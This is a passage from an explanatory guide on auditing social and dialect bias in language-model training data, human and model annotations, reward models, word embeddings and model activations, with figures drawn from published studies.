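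Real features of a dialect don't prove that a speaker of it wrote the text. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with such features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written, and others came from companies using the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out of C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which poorly represent how people talk to a chatbot.

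### What the text says about whom

Even text from a perfectly representative sample of writers can carry historical bias, since writers from every group describe the same unjust world.

Balancing a corpus by author gender does not remove a bias that men and women share. Suppose men write "he" for 75% of the doctors they mention, women do so for 65%, and both mention doctors equally often. The corpus will use "he" for 73% of its doctors if men wrote 80% of the text, and for 70% if men and women each wrote half. Removing all the text by men would lower the figure only to 65%, the lowest that any mix of the two groups can produce. To reach 50%, a developer has to select texts by their content or change what they say.

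The second check therefore counts mentions instead of authors. Sometimes a simple count is enough to show a problem. Gururangan and colleagues found that the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often include seven US presidents and only one woman, Queen Victoria.

Counting what a text implies about people is harder. Dodge and colleagues first put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model pretrained on C4. Each question forced a choice between two of 15 ethnicities, for example whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the most unfavourable for "Arab". The researchers then examined C4 and found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

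The two results are consistent, but Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link. The word count also doesn't separate prejudice from news, since a paragraph about a war is full of negative words even when its author isn't hostile to anyone. A model can learn the association from accurate reports as well as from hostile ones, so this is less of a problem for tracing historical bias than it may seem. It is more of a problem when choosing a remedy, because few people would want a developer to delete accurate reports of a war.

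Choosing which sources to include may help reduce bias. In C4's *New York Times* articles, the gap between the two words was 4.5 points instead of 7.5, and in its Al Jazeera articles there was no gap. But choosing sources to reduce one bias may well increase another, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone could control many biases at once this way.

Adding more text by or about a group can make bias worse. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that 24.5% of the African American English texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes, but their agreement on this question was no better than chance, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, a developer who simply collected more pages that look like this dialect would also collect more imitations and advertising, and Deas and colleagues warn that greater representation can carry such risks.

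### What the filters removed

Raw web text contains a great deal of spam, code and pornography, so developers filter it. The makers of C4 discarded any page with a word from a blocklist, which someone had first compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this step. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. (These labels came from the same dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues used, so they share its faults.)

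Discarding many of these documents served no purpose. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science or law. Pages about sexual orientation were especially likely to be discarded. In a small sample of these that the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

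Yet the blocklist is not the main reason African American English is so rare in C4. According to Deas and colleagues, the dialect makes up 0.07% of the documents with the blocklist and 0.11% without it. The main cause must be either what people put on the web or C4's other filters. A language filter kept only pages that a program rated at least 99% likely to be English, and further filters cut the 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million even without the blocklist. Shah and colleagues cite reports that language-identification programs have difficulty with African American English, so it would be reasonable to examine the language filter next.

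Classifiers that score the "quality" of a text now do much of the filtering, and they are harder to inspect than a blocklist, which anyone can read. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier OpenAI described for GPT-3, training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of the web. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores.

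Each effect is small, but they add up. The average score rises by one percentage point when home values double, or when the share of adults with a degree goes up by 17 points. By the study's figures, a school whose county is 70 points less rural, with 34 points more graduates and four times the home values, would score nearly 9 points higher. Together, the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's topic can matter far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food.

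Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable, but they dispute the word "quality". The classifier gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets, and it ranked prize-winning plays and poetry below amateur fan fiction. A developer might still prefer an essay on an election to a restaurant review on the grounds that it teaches a model more, but Gururangan and colleagues ask developers to say what they selected for and why.

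Many developers now select pages for their educational value. They ask a large language model to rate a sample of pages, usually from 0 to 5, and train a small classifier to predict the ratings across the whole corpus. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three such classifiers on 100,000 web pages. They had a language model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia while keeping its information. Average scores rose with all three classifiers, in one case from 1.17 to 1.60, and roughly 5% to 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance.

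They did not compare social groups, but their result is a reason to do so. If a page can be excluded for its style alone, people who write least like an encyclopedia will have the largest share of their pages excluded. Counts by Deas and colleagues are consistent with this. African American English makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb, a large open corpus, but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the version that keeps only educational pages. Part of this thirtyfold drop may come from removing lyrics and chat that no textbook would contain.

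The direction of such a bias depends on which examples of good text the developer chose. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier gave longer articles higher scores, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that a classifier using different reference text gave higher scores to shorter ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that findings about one filter apply to another.

Deas and colleagues also tried 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. This is limited evidence of bias because they counted a text as dialect if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, the human annotators had found dialect features in fewer than a third of such texts. Some filters may therefore have correctly removed texts that were not in the dialect, such as lists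 of search terms. A better test would use texts that speakers of the dialect had confirmed, and compare them with mainstream texts on the same subjects.

### Text that models write for training

Developers now rewrite pages as well as accept or reject them. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a small German-first model for phones. Its developers scored German web pages for educational value, then rephrased those that came close to the standard to improve their quality. Others write new training text from scratch, as the makers of K2-Horizon did on a very large scale.

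An auditor who only counts documents can miss what rephrasing removes. For example, rephrasing a Bavarian forum post about mending a pump could keep the advice but lose the dialect. To detect this, the auditor has to measure the dialect in both the original and the rephrased version.

When a model wrote the text from scratch, the auditor can find out which model wrote it, from what instructions and with what source material, since it makes little sense to ask which group the author belonged to. The second check still works, because the auditor can count the pronouns used for doctors in 10,000 machine-written pages just as in human ones. The result is also easier to act on than with web text, because a developer who finds too few women among the doctors can change the instructions and generate the pages again.

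### Reweighting an unbalanced corpus

When the authors do not match the users, a developer can give some texts more weight. Take a corpus of 1,000 documents, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, for a population of users that is half A and half B. The weight for each group is its target share divided by its actual share:

- Group A: 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625
- Group B: 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5

Each group now counts as 500 documents, and a document from B counts four times as much as one from A. The table compares this weighting with removing documents from the larger group and collecting more from the smaller one, two other remedies that Hovy and Prabhumoye discuss.

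| Remedy | Documents from A | Documents from B | Effective balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80 : 20 |
| Reweight | 800, each counting 0.625 | 200, each counting 2.5 | 50 : 50 |
| Cut A | 200 | 200 | 50 : 50 |
| Collect more from B | 800 | 800 | 50 : 50 |

Only the last remedy adds any information about B. Suppose half of B's writers use a certain phrase. An estimate from 200 documents will typically miss the true figure by about 3.5 percentage points, whether each document counts once or 2.5 times. Reweighting also makes an overall average less precise. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², gives 1,000² ÷ 1,562.5 = 640 here, so the 1,000 weighted documents give only as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

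When a group has very few documents, reweighting magnifies the quirks of individual writers. If the corpus had 100 documents, 20 of them from B, one eccentric writer from B would supply 1% of the text before reweighting and 2.5% after it. To raise African American English from 0.07% of C4 to 10%, a developer would have to give each document in the dialect a weight of about 143. A model trained on the same page 143 times might well memorise it, and annotators judged that about half of the pages with dialect features did not come from native speakers. The developer would then need new text, which should come from people who speak the dialect and have agreed to provide it.

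Reweighting also requires the developer to know which group each document belongs to. That may be possible for a survey or a set of customer messages, but for billions of anonymous web pages the developer has to rely on a classifier, which makes the errors already described.

### What developers disclose

Most of these checks depend on records kept from the start. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a document that accompanies a data set and describes why its makers chose the texts, which varieties of language the texts contain, and who wrote and annotated them. Hovy and Prabhumoye write that later researchers can use the statement to assess a bias they have noticed, and that writing it makes the developers think about what they have collected. They add that a data set also needs monitoring for as long as people use it.

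Data statements suit small collections better than the web, where nobody knows who wrote most pages. Dodge and colleagues therefore ask for documentation that a developer can produce at any scale, covering the websites and dates the text came from, what the text contains, and what the filters removed. The removed text is the easiest to neglect because it is not in the finished corpus. They could measure the effect of C4's blocklist only because they rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist, and they estimate that running the scripts to recreate C4 costs thousands of dollars.

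Outsiders still can't do this check for the best-known commercial models. Deas and colleagues had no access to the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they studied open ones, including some that imitate commercial collections. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the origins of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque". A list of websites would answer part of the first question. To answer the other two, a developer would have to share the filters, samples of the text, and some of what the filters rejected.

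The EU's AI Act will require some of this work for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Under Article 10, providers must use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce any they find. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," July 2026).

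Article 10 fits a company that trains a classifier on its own records better than one that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model. The second company can examine the job applications it adds, but the stereotypes may have come from pretraining text it has never seen. It can ask its supplier for the records, and if the supplier refuses, it can only test how the finished model behaves.

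## Checking human labels and human feedback

Even when the right people wrote the training text, others may have labelled it in a way that is unfair to one group. The same can happen when people rate an assistant's answers. An investigator therefore needs to know who labelled the texts, what instructions they had, and whether people from the affected group would have labelled the texts differently.

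### Four ways labels go wrong

Hovy and Prabhumoye describe three ways in which annotators, the people who label data, introduce bias. Some are bored or in a hurry. Some disagree for good reasons, like linguists who analyse the term "social media" differently. Others don't know the norms of the people whose writing they judge. A fourth problem starts before labelling, with whoever wrote the instructions. If the developer has kept every annotator's answers, and not only the final labels, each problem shows up differently in those answers.

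| Fault | What the answers look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless annotators | Someone often disagrees with everyone else, and with their own earlier answers | Show some texts twice |
| Defensible disagreement | Annotators form stable camps, each consistent with itself | Ask people in each camp for their reasons |
| Unfamiliar norms | Annotators agree with one another but give one group's texts a bad label more often | Ask people who know the norms to relabel a sample |
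| Biased instructions | Everyone leans the same way, towards the examples in the guidelines | Relabel a sample under different instructions |

Developers usually judge label quality by how well annotators agree. This does little to catch errors caused by unfamiliar norms or biased instructions, because annotators who share a misunderstanding will also agree with each other.

Careless labeling can also introduce social bias if the errors aren't random and affect some groups more than others. For example, an annotator who skims for swear words will make most mistakes on texts by people who swear at their friends. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings used to train assistants and found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict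 on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Dialect and hate-speech labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that researchers often used to train hate-speech classifiers. A program estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).

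They then trained a classifier on each collection. In the table, "wrongly flagged" means the share of tweets that the classifier labeled offensive or abusive but the annotators did not.

| Training collection | Dialect tweets wrongly flagged | White-aligned tweets wrongly flagged | Accuracy, dialect | Accuracy, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

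The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on dialect tweets, yet it wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive ones. It misclassified 5.7% of dialect tweets overall, which is possible only if the annotators had labeled at least 87% of them offensive. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that this classifier worked better for these writers.

These figures do not prove that the labels were at fault. The makers of the smaller collection searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database, so the dialect tweets they gathered may have been cruder than average. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that overamplification could also contribute. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found that classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data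 flagged the dialect at higher rates. A quirk of one collection is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but the other explanations remain possible.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because they kept the tweets the same and changed only what annotators knew. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five answers for each under three conditions, with different workers each time. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, with a note that dialect can hint at the author's race. The rest read instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

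| What workers knew | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the changes from the first row were statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. So more than a fifth of the "yes" answers about other people's offence depended on not knowing the dialect.

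The experiment can't establish which figure is right. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey, warns that such hints can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. People who speak the dialect would provide a better standard than outsiders given a hint.

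### What annotators believe

Ignorance of a dialect is only part of the explanation. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five were merely vulgar.

People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. For the dialect posts, the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the dialect posts, though with only about 83 Black participants and five posts, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, hiring annotators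 by race may not fix labels for a dialect.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative annotators rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist. The researchers also tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

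### What the instructions suggest

Even well-chosen annotators tend to follow the examples they see. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 benchmarks with test items written by crowd workers. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one pattern, and so did about 61% of the items the workers wrote. For one benchmark, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", as did about 59% of the workers' questions. For two benchmarks, the main pattern was much rarer in items written without examples, which suggests that the examples had caused it.

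These patterns concern wording rather than social groups, and most of the workers were writing questions, so they are only indirect evidence about social bias in labels. But the same thing could happen at the council that sorts repair requests. If its guidelines illustrate "urgent" with six messages in the standard language, staff may expect urgent requests to sound like that. Someone can check in minutes whether the examples are all in the standard language.

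### What a majority vote erases

Most developers reduce several annotators' answers to one label by majority vote. Suppose five council staff label 100 requests in the local dialect, which only two of them speak. All five agree on 60 requests. The other 40 contain a phrase that dialect speakers use for something dangerous but others take for a mild complaint. The two speakers mark all 40 as urgent and their three colleagues mark them as routine, so the majority vote labels them routine.

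Each of these votes ends three to two, so the finished data set records all 40 requests as routine and doesn't show that the people who understood the phrase consistently disagreed. The usual quality check would miss this too. Five annotators make ten pairs, and four of those pairs agree on each disputed request. Over all 100 requests, that gives (60 × 10 + 40 × 4) ÷ 1,000, or 76% agreement. In the 2019 experiment, agreement among workers on whether a tweet could offend someone was also 76%, which Sap and colleagues described as frequent agreement.

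Hiring in proportion to the population would not solve the problem. If 25% of the city's residents speak the dialect and the council draws panels of five at random, speakers will form a majority on only about one panel in ten.

Hovy and Prabhumoye discuss three remedies. One is a statistical model that estimates the true label and each annotator's reliability together. It is good at catching people who click at random, but it assumes that each text has a single correct label. At the council it would probably make matters worse. The two speakers agree with the majority on 60 of 100 requests, while their colleagues agree with it on all 100, so the model would rate the speakers as unreliable and give their answers less weight.

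Another remedy is to train on the annotators' disagreement. The classifier could learn that the disputed requests are 40% likely to be urgent, or make smaller adjustments when annotators easily confuse two labels. This keeps the minority's judgement in the data but may not change the outcome. A classifier that marks a request as urgent only when the likelihood is above 50% will still label all 40 disputed requests routine, unless the council lowers the threshold or sends doubtful cases to a clerk.

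The council could also choose annotators who share the writers' norms, or train the ones it has. Doing so would correct all 40 labels here, but it costs more. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that experts and crowd workers show similar biases when they label hate speech, so the council should test whether candidates understand the dialect rather than rely on their reputation for expertise.

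Reliability models are suitable when annotators are careless, training on disagreement when a text has several defensible labels, and matched annotators when the original annotators do not know the relevant norms. If the instructions are at fault, the developer has to rewrite them and collect new labels.

No inspection can settle whether a joke is offensive in the way a repair crew's visit can settle whether a pipe is broken. For labels of this kind, Sap and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' attitudes and backgrounds and modelling how ratings vary with them, but the developer still has to decide whose judgement the system should follow.

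### How ratings shape an assistant

In post-training, annotators usually judge a generative model's answers by choosing between them. A common procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator chooses the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones.
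4. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well, while limiting how far it moves from the model it started as.

For the third step, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y<sub>1</sub> ≻ y<sub>2</sub> | x) = exp r(x, y<sub>1</sub>) ÷ [exp r(x, y<sub>1</sub>) + exp r(x, y<sub>2</sub>)]

Here x is the prompt, y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> are the answers, r is the score, and ≻ means "is preferred to". If annotators compare pairs of equally helpful answers, one in standard English and one in a dialect, and choose the standard one 70% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the standard answer ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, higher.

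In the fourth step, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), training makes the new probability of an answer approximately proportional to its old probability times exp(β · r), where r is the answer's score and β sets how much the score counts. If both answers were equally likely before, the assistant will choose standard English 70% of the time with β = 1 and 93% of the time with β = 3, so a mild preference among annotators can become a nearly fixed habit in the assistant.

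### Who gives the ratings

Outsiders seldom learn who these annotators are. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Google's first report on its Gemini models mentions considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but does not make clear whether these included preference ratings. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses the public data set PRISM because other public data sets rarely include such details about their raters.

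*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes another exception, the Community Alignment data set. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, earned $28 to $90 an hour, and were told to follow their own opinions. Half of them completed 26 conversations or fewer, while some completed many more. An auditor should therefore count each group's share of the ratings as well as its share of the annotators.

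*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that whether that share should match the population depends on what the ratings are for. If annotators supply evidence that designers lack, the developer needs a wide range of people, since a member of a very small group may notice a harm that everyone else misses. If annotators have authority to decide on the public's behalf, they should resemble a small, randomly chosen legislature. The council's two dialect speakers should have prevailed on the evidence view, because they knew what the phrase meant, but on the authority view they lost a fair vote.

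### How reward models score different groups

Investigators who can't find out who gave the ratings can still test a reward model if the developer has released it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The texts were then converted into African American English, using rules that speakers had checked. All 17 models picked the chosen answer less often after the conversion, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model favoured a refusal in standard English but an answer containing a PIN in the dialect.

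The models also gave the converted answers lower scores than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference. Part of the penalty may therefore arise because the conversions sound artificial. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because most were tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

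Even when the prompt was in African American English, every model scored an answer in mainstream English higher than one in the dialect. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the penalty is uniform. Ten reward models scored each correct answer twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in the dialect. On average, they favoured the standard version for algorithm problems and the dialect version for logic and planning, with no significant difference in mathematics. All the effects were small. An auditor who tested only one kind of task could report a bias in either direction, depending on the task.

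The pattern is steadier for opinions. In the 2025 study, Elle compared seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 American demographic groups. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with Southerners with less formal education.

Developers usually build reward models from existing language models, so a reward model can be biased even if its annotators were not. Christian and colleagues trained two reward models on identical ratings with identical settings, one built from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama version ranked words about achievement and independence higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about love and relationships higher. More ratings narrowed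 the gap, but offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. These differences concern values rather than the treatment of social groups, but an investigator who finds a skewed score should still examine the underlying model as well as the ratings.

Mire and colleagues suggest another partial cause, a shortage of African American English in the texts that annotators compare. That would be selection bias rather than label bias.

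### Language models as annotators

Many developers now have a language model label the data or choose the better answer. There is a good case for this, since studies cited in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that models matched or beat the average accuracy of human annotators, including on hate speech. But average accuracy can hide a difference between groups, as it did with the tweets.

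In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models 35 pairs of short texts and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Each pair had the same content in standard American English and African American English. The table shows how much the average share of "yes" answers changed from the standard version to the African American English version.

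| Question | Change in "yes" answers | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Someone might defend the answers on professional tone as an accurate report of how many employers hear the dialect, but not the answers on toxicity or anger, because the content had not changed.

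Törnberg also inserted names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies. These effects were much smaller, and on hiring they were reversed, with all 19 models favouring people with Black names over those with white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected the form of bias that auditors check most often. Someone who tested only how names affect hiring would have missed the 31-point penalty for dialect.

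Researchers usually check a machine annotator by comparing its labels with human labels on a small sample, but this is unlikely to reveal such gaps. If 20 of 200 sampled texts are in the dialect, a 9-point difference amounts to about two texts. The human labels may also contain the same error.

Taking a vote among several models does not help much either, because the 19 models, which came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, nearly always leaned the same way. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) likewise reports a consistent pattern across three collections of content-moderation labels. The models' labels were furthest from those of annotators in the categories 18–30, male and sub-Saharan Africa, and closest to those of annotators in the categories 30–50, female and Oceania.

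Instructions also affect how models label text. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found that they often confused labels and were highly sensitive to small changes in the wording of the task. Before using a model to label texts, a developer should have people who know the relevant dialect or language label a few hundred of them, compare the model's errors across groups, and repeat the test with reworded instructions.

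## Checking what the model learns and amplifies

A model can be biased even if its training text and labels pass every check. An investigator looks for semantic bias in the numbers that represent words inside the model. To find overamplification, the investigator compares the model's outputs with its training data.

### Measuring stereotypes in word vectors

GloVe, a 2014 method, makes word embeddings by counting which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Each word gets a vector, in this case a list of 300 numbers. The method places "doctor" near "surgeon" without using definitions of either word. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

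In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used this measure to test for stereotypes. They adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant". For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean<sub>a∈A</sub> cos(w, a) − mean<sub>b∈B</sub> cos(w, b)

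A positive value means that w is closer to A. To compare two sets of target words, X and Y, the test takes the difference between their average associations and divides it by the standard deviation across all the target words:

d = [mean<sub>x∈X</sub> s(x, A, B) − mean<sub>y∈Y</sub> s(y, A, B)] ÷ SD<sub>w∈X∪Y</sub> s(w, A, B)

The largest possible value of d is 2. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which X is the first two words and Y the last two:

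| Target word | Average cosine with "he" and "man" | Average cosine with "she" and "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| engineer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| librarian | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

The averages are 0.12 for X and −0.14 for Y, and the standard deviation is about 0.138, so d = 0.26 ÷ 0.138, or about 1.88. That is a very large effect, but four words are too few to rule out chance. The test regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large. With two words in each set, there are only six groupings, including the original, so the probability can't fall below one in six. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870.

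Caliskan and colleagues tested word vectors built from 840 billion tokens of web text. The vectors associated flowers with pleasantness more than insects (effect size 1.50), European American names with pleasantness more than African American names (1.41), and male names with careers and female names with family (1.81). The vectors also contained accurate information about jobs, since the gender associations of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States.

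As with other biases, whether an association is a fault depends on how it is used. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the 2016 draft of the study by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, gives the example of a program that works out from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. That program needs the same associations that would do harm in a program that assesses applicants.

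Most of this bias comes from stereotypes in the source text, but the learning method may strengthen it. Caliskan and colleagues note that pilot studies with raw counts of neighbouring words gave much weaker results than vectors did. An investigator with access to the text could run the test on both the counts and the vectors to see how much the method adds. This comparison would not show whether a high score predicts what a finished system will do.

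### Why early removal methods hid the stereotypes

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. In outline, the method is to subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a "gender direction", measure how far each word lies along it, and set that distance to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. After this change, "nurse", for example, is as close to "he" as to "she".

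In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 most towards "she", and had a program sort their treated vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before treatment. With a second method, which gathers gender information into one number during training so that developers can discard it, accuracy was still 85.6%. These were the most strongly gendered words, so the match would probably be weaker for ordinary vocabulary.

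The stereotypes remained because the treatment changes a word's distance from "he" and "she" but hardly changes its distance from other words. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for gender and one for caring: "nurse" (−0.6, 0.8), "caregiver" (−0.5, 0.9) and "captain" (0.6, −0.7). Setting the first number to zero leaves "nurse" close to "caregiver" and far from "captain". A résumé program that has learned to mark down applicants who write "nurse" would probably also mark down those who write "caregiver".

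A developer who deletes the gender direction and then measures bias along it will always find none. The check has to use a different measure, such as whether a classifier can still predict which gender each word was originally biased toward. Gonen and Goldberg tested this on 4,000 words treated with the first method, and their classifier was right 89% of the time.

### Inside large language models

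A large language model computes new numbers for a word in every sentence and at every layer, so it has no single vector for "nurse" to test. Researchers instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) averaged a model's activations for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction. If the averages were 4 for men and −2 for women, every text would get a value of 1.

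They tried this on hiring decisions. Models that had seemed fair in simple tests became biased when the prompt described the company's culture or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, and interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Editing the activations reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. This is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg, since a model may stop acting on race or gender in one task while traces of both remain inside it.

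The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what the associations in word vectors would suggest. Simply copying old stereotypes can't explain that. Karvonen and Marks did not trace the cause, but post-training would be a sensible place to look.

Other attempts to locate bias inside models have been less successful. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) searched the last four layers of three small open models for individual units associated with race and ethnicity. Some units associated with Native Americans favoured words such as "colonial". Reversing the units it found changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025), by contrast, traced bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 to a few layers. Both findings can be true because a single layer contains thousands of units.

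Chandna and colleagues found that removal also made the models worse at unrelated tasks such as recognising names, and that further training moved the bias to different components, even when the training had nothing to do with bias. A developer who edits a model this way has to check it again after each round of training. *CogBias* (2026) suggests that social bias may be an especially hard target. It reports that, in two models with about 70 billion parameters, classifiers that read the activations were less accurate for social biases than for other kinds, such as errors of judgement.

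The same word can also have more than one meaning inside a model. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. When the models were asked directly whether they agreed with negative statements about "black", the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the post-trained model 8.1%. But when they were asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the share of stereotyped answers (50% would be neutral) rose from 64.1% to 91.4% after post-training.

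Sun and colleagues found that post-training had made a smaller version of the model more likely to treat "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt was ambiguous. They argue that a model will not apply its safeguards if it does not represent race. When they inserted activations from a prompt about race, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

In the same study, the large model still gave 93.6% stereotyped pairings when the prompt stated that the words were colours, so part of the effect may come from what English speakers associate with the colour black. With names typical of Black and white people, the figure was only 38.5%. The study is therefore weaker evidence that post-training increased racial bias than the 91.4% figure alone would be.

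### Why training for accuracy can widen a gap

A classifier can gain accuracy by exaggerating a small difference in its data. Suppose a quarter of the requests sent to the council are too vague for a classifier to judge from their content. Of these vague requests, 60% of those from the city centre and 40% of those from the dialect district are urgent. If both areas send equally many, a classifier that ignores the district can get only half of them right. One that marks all those from the centre as urgent and all those from the dialect district as routine gets 60% right.

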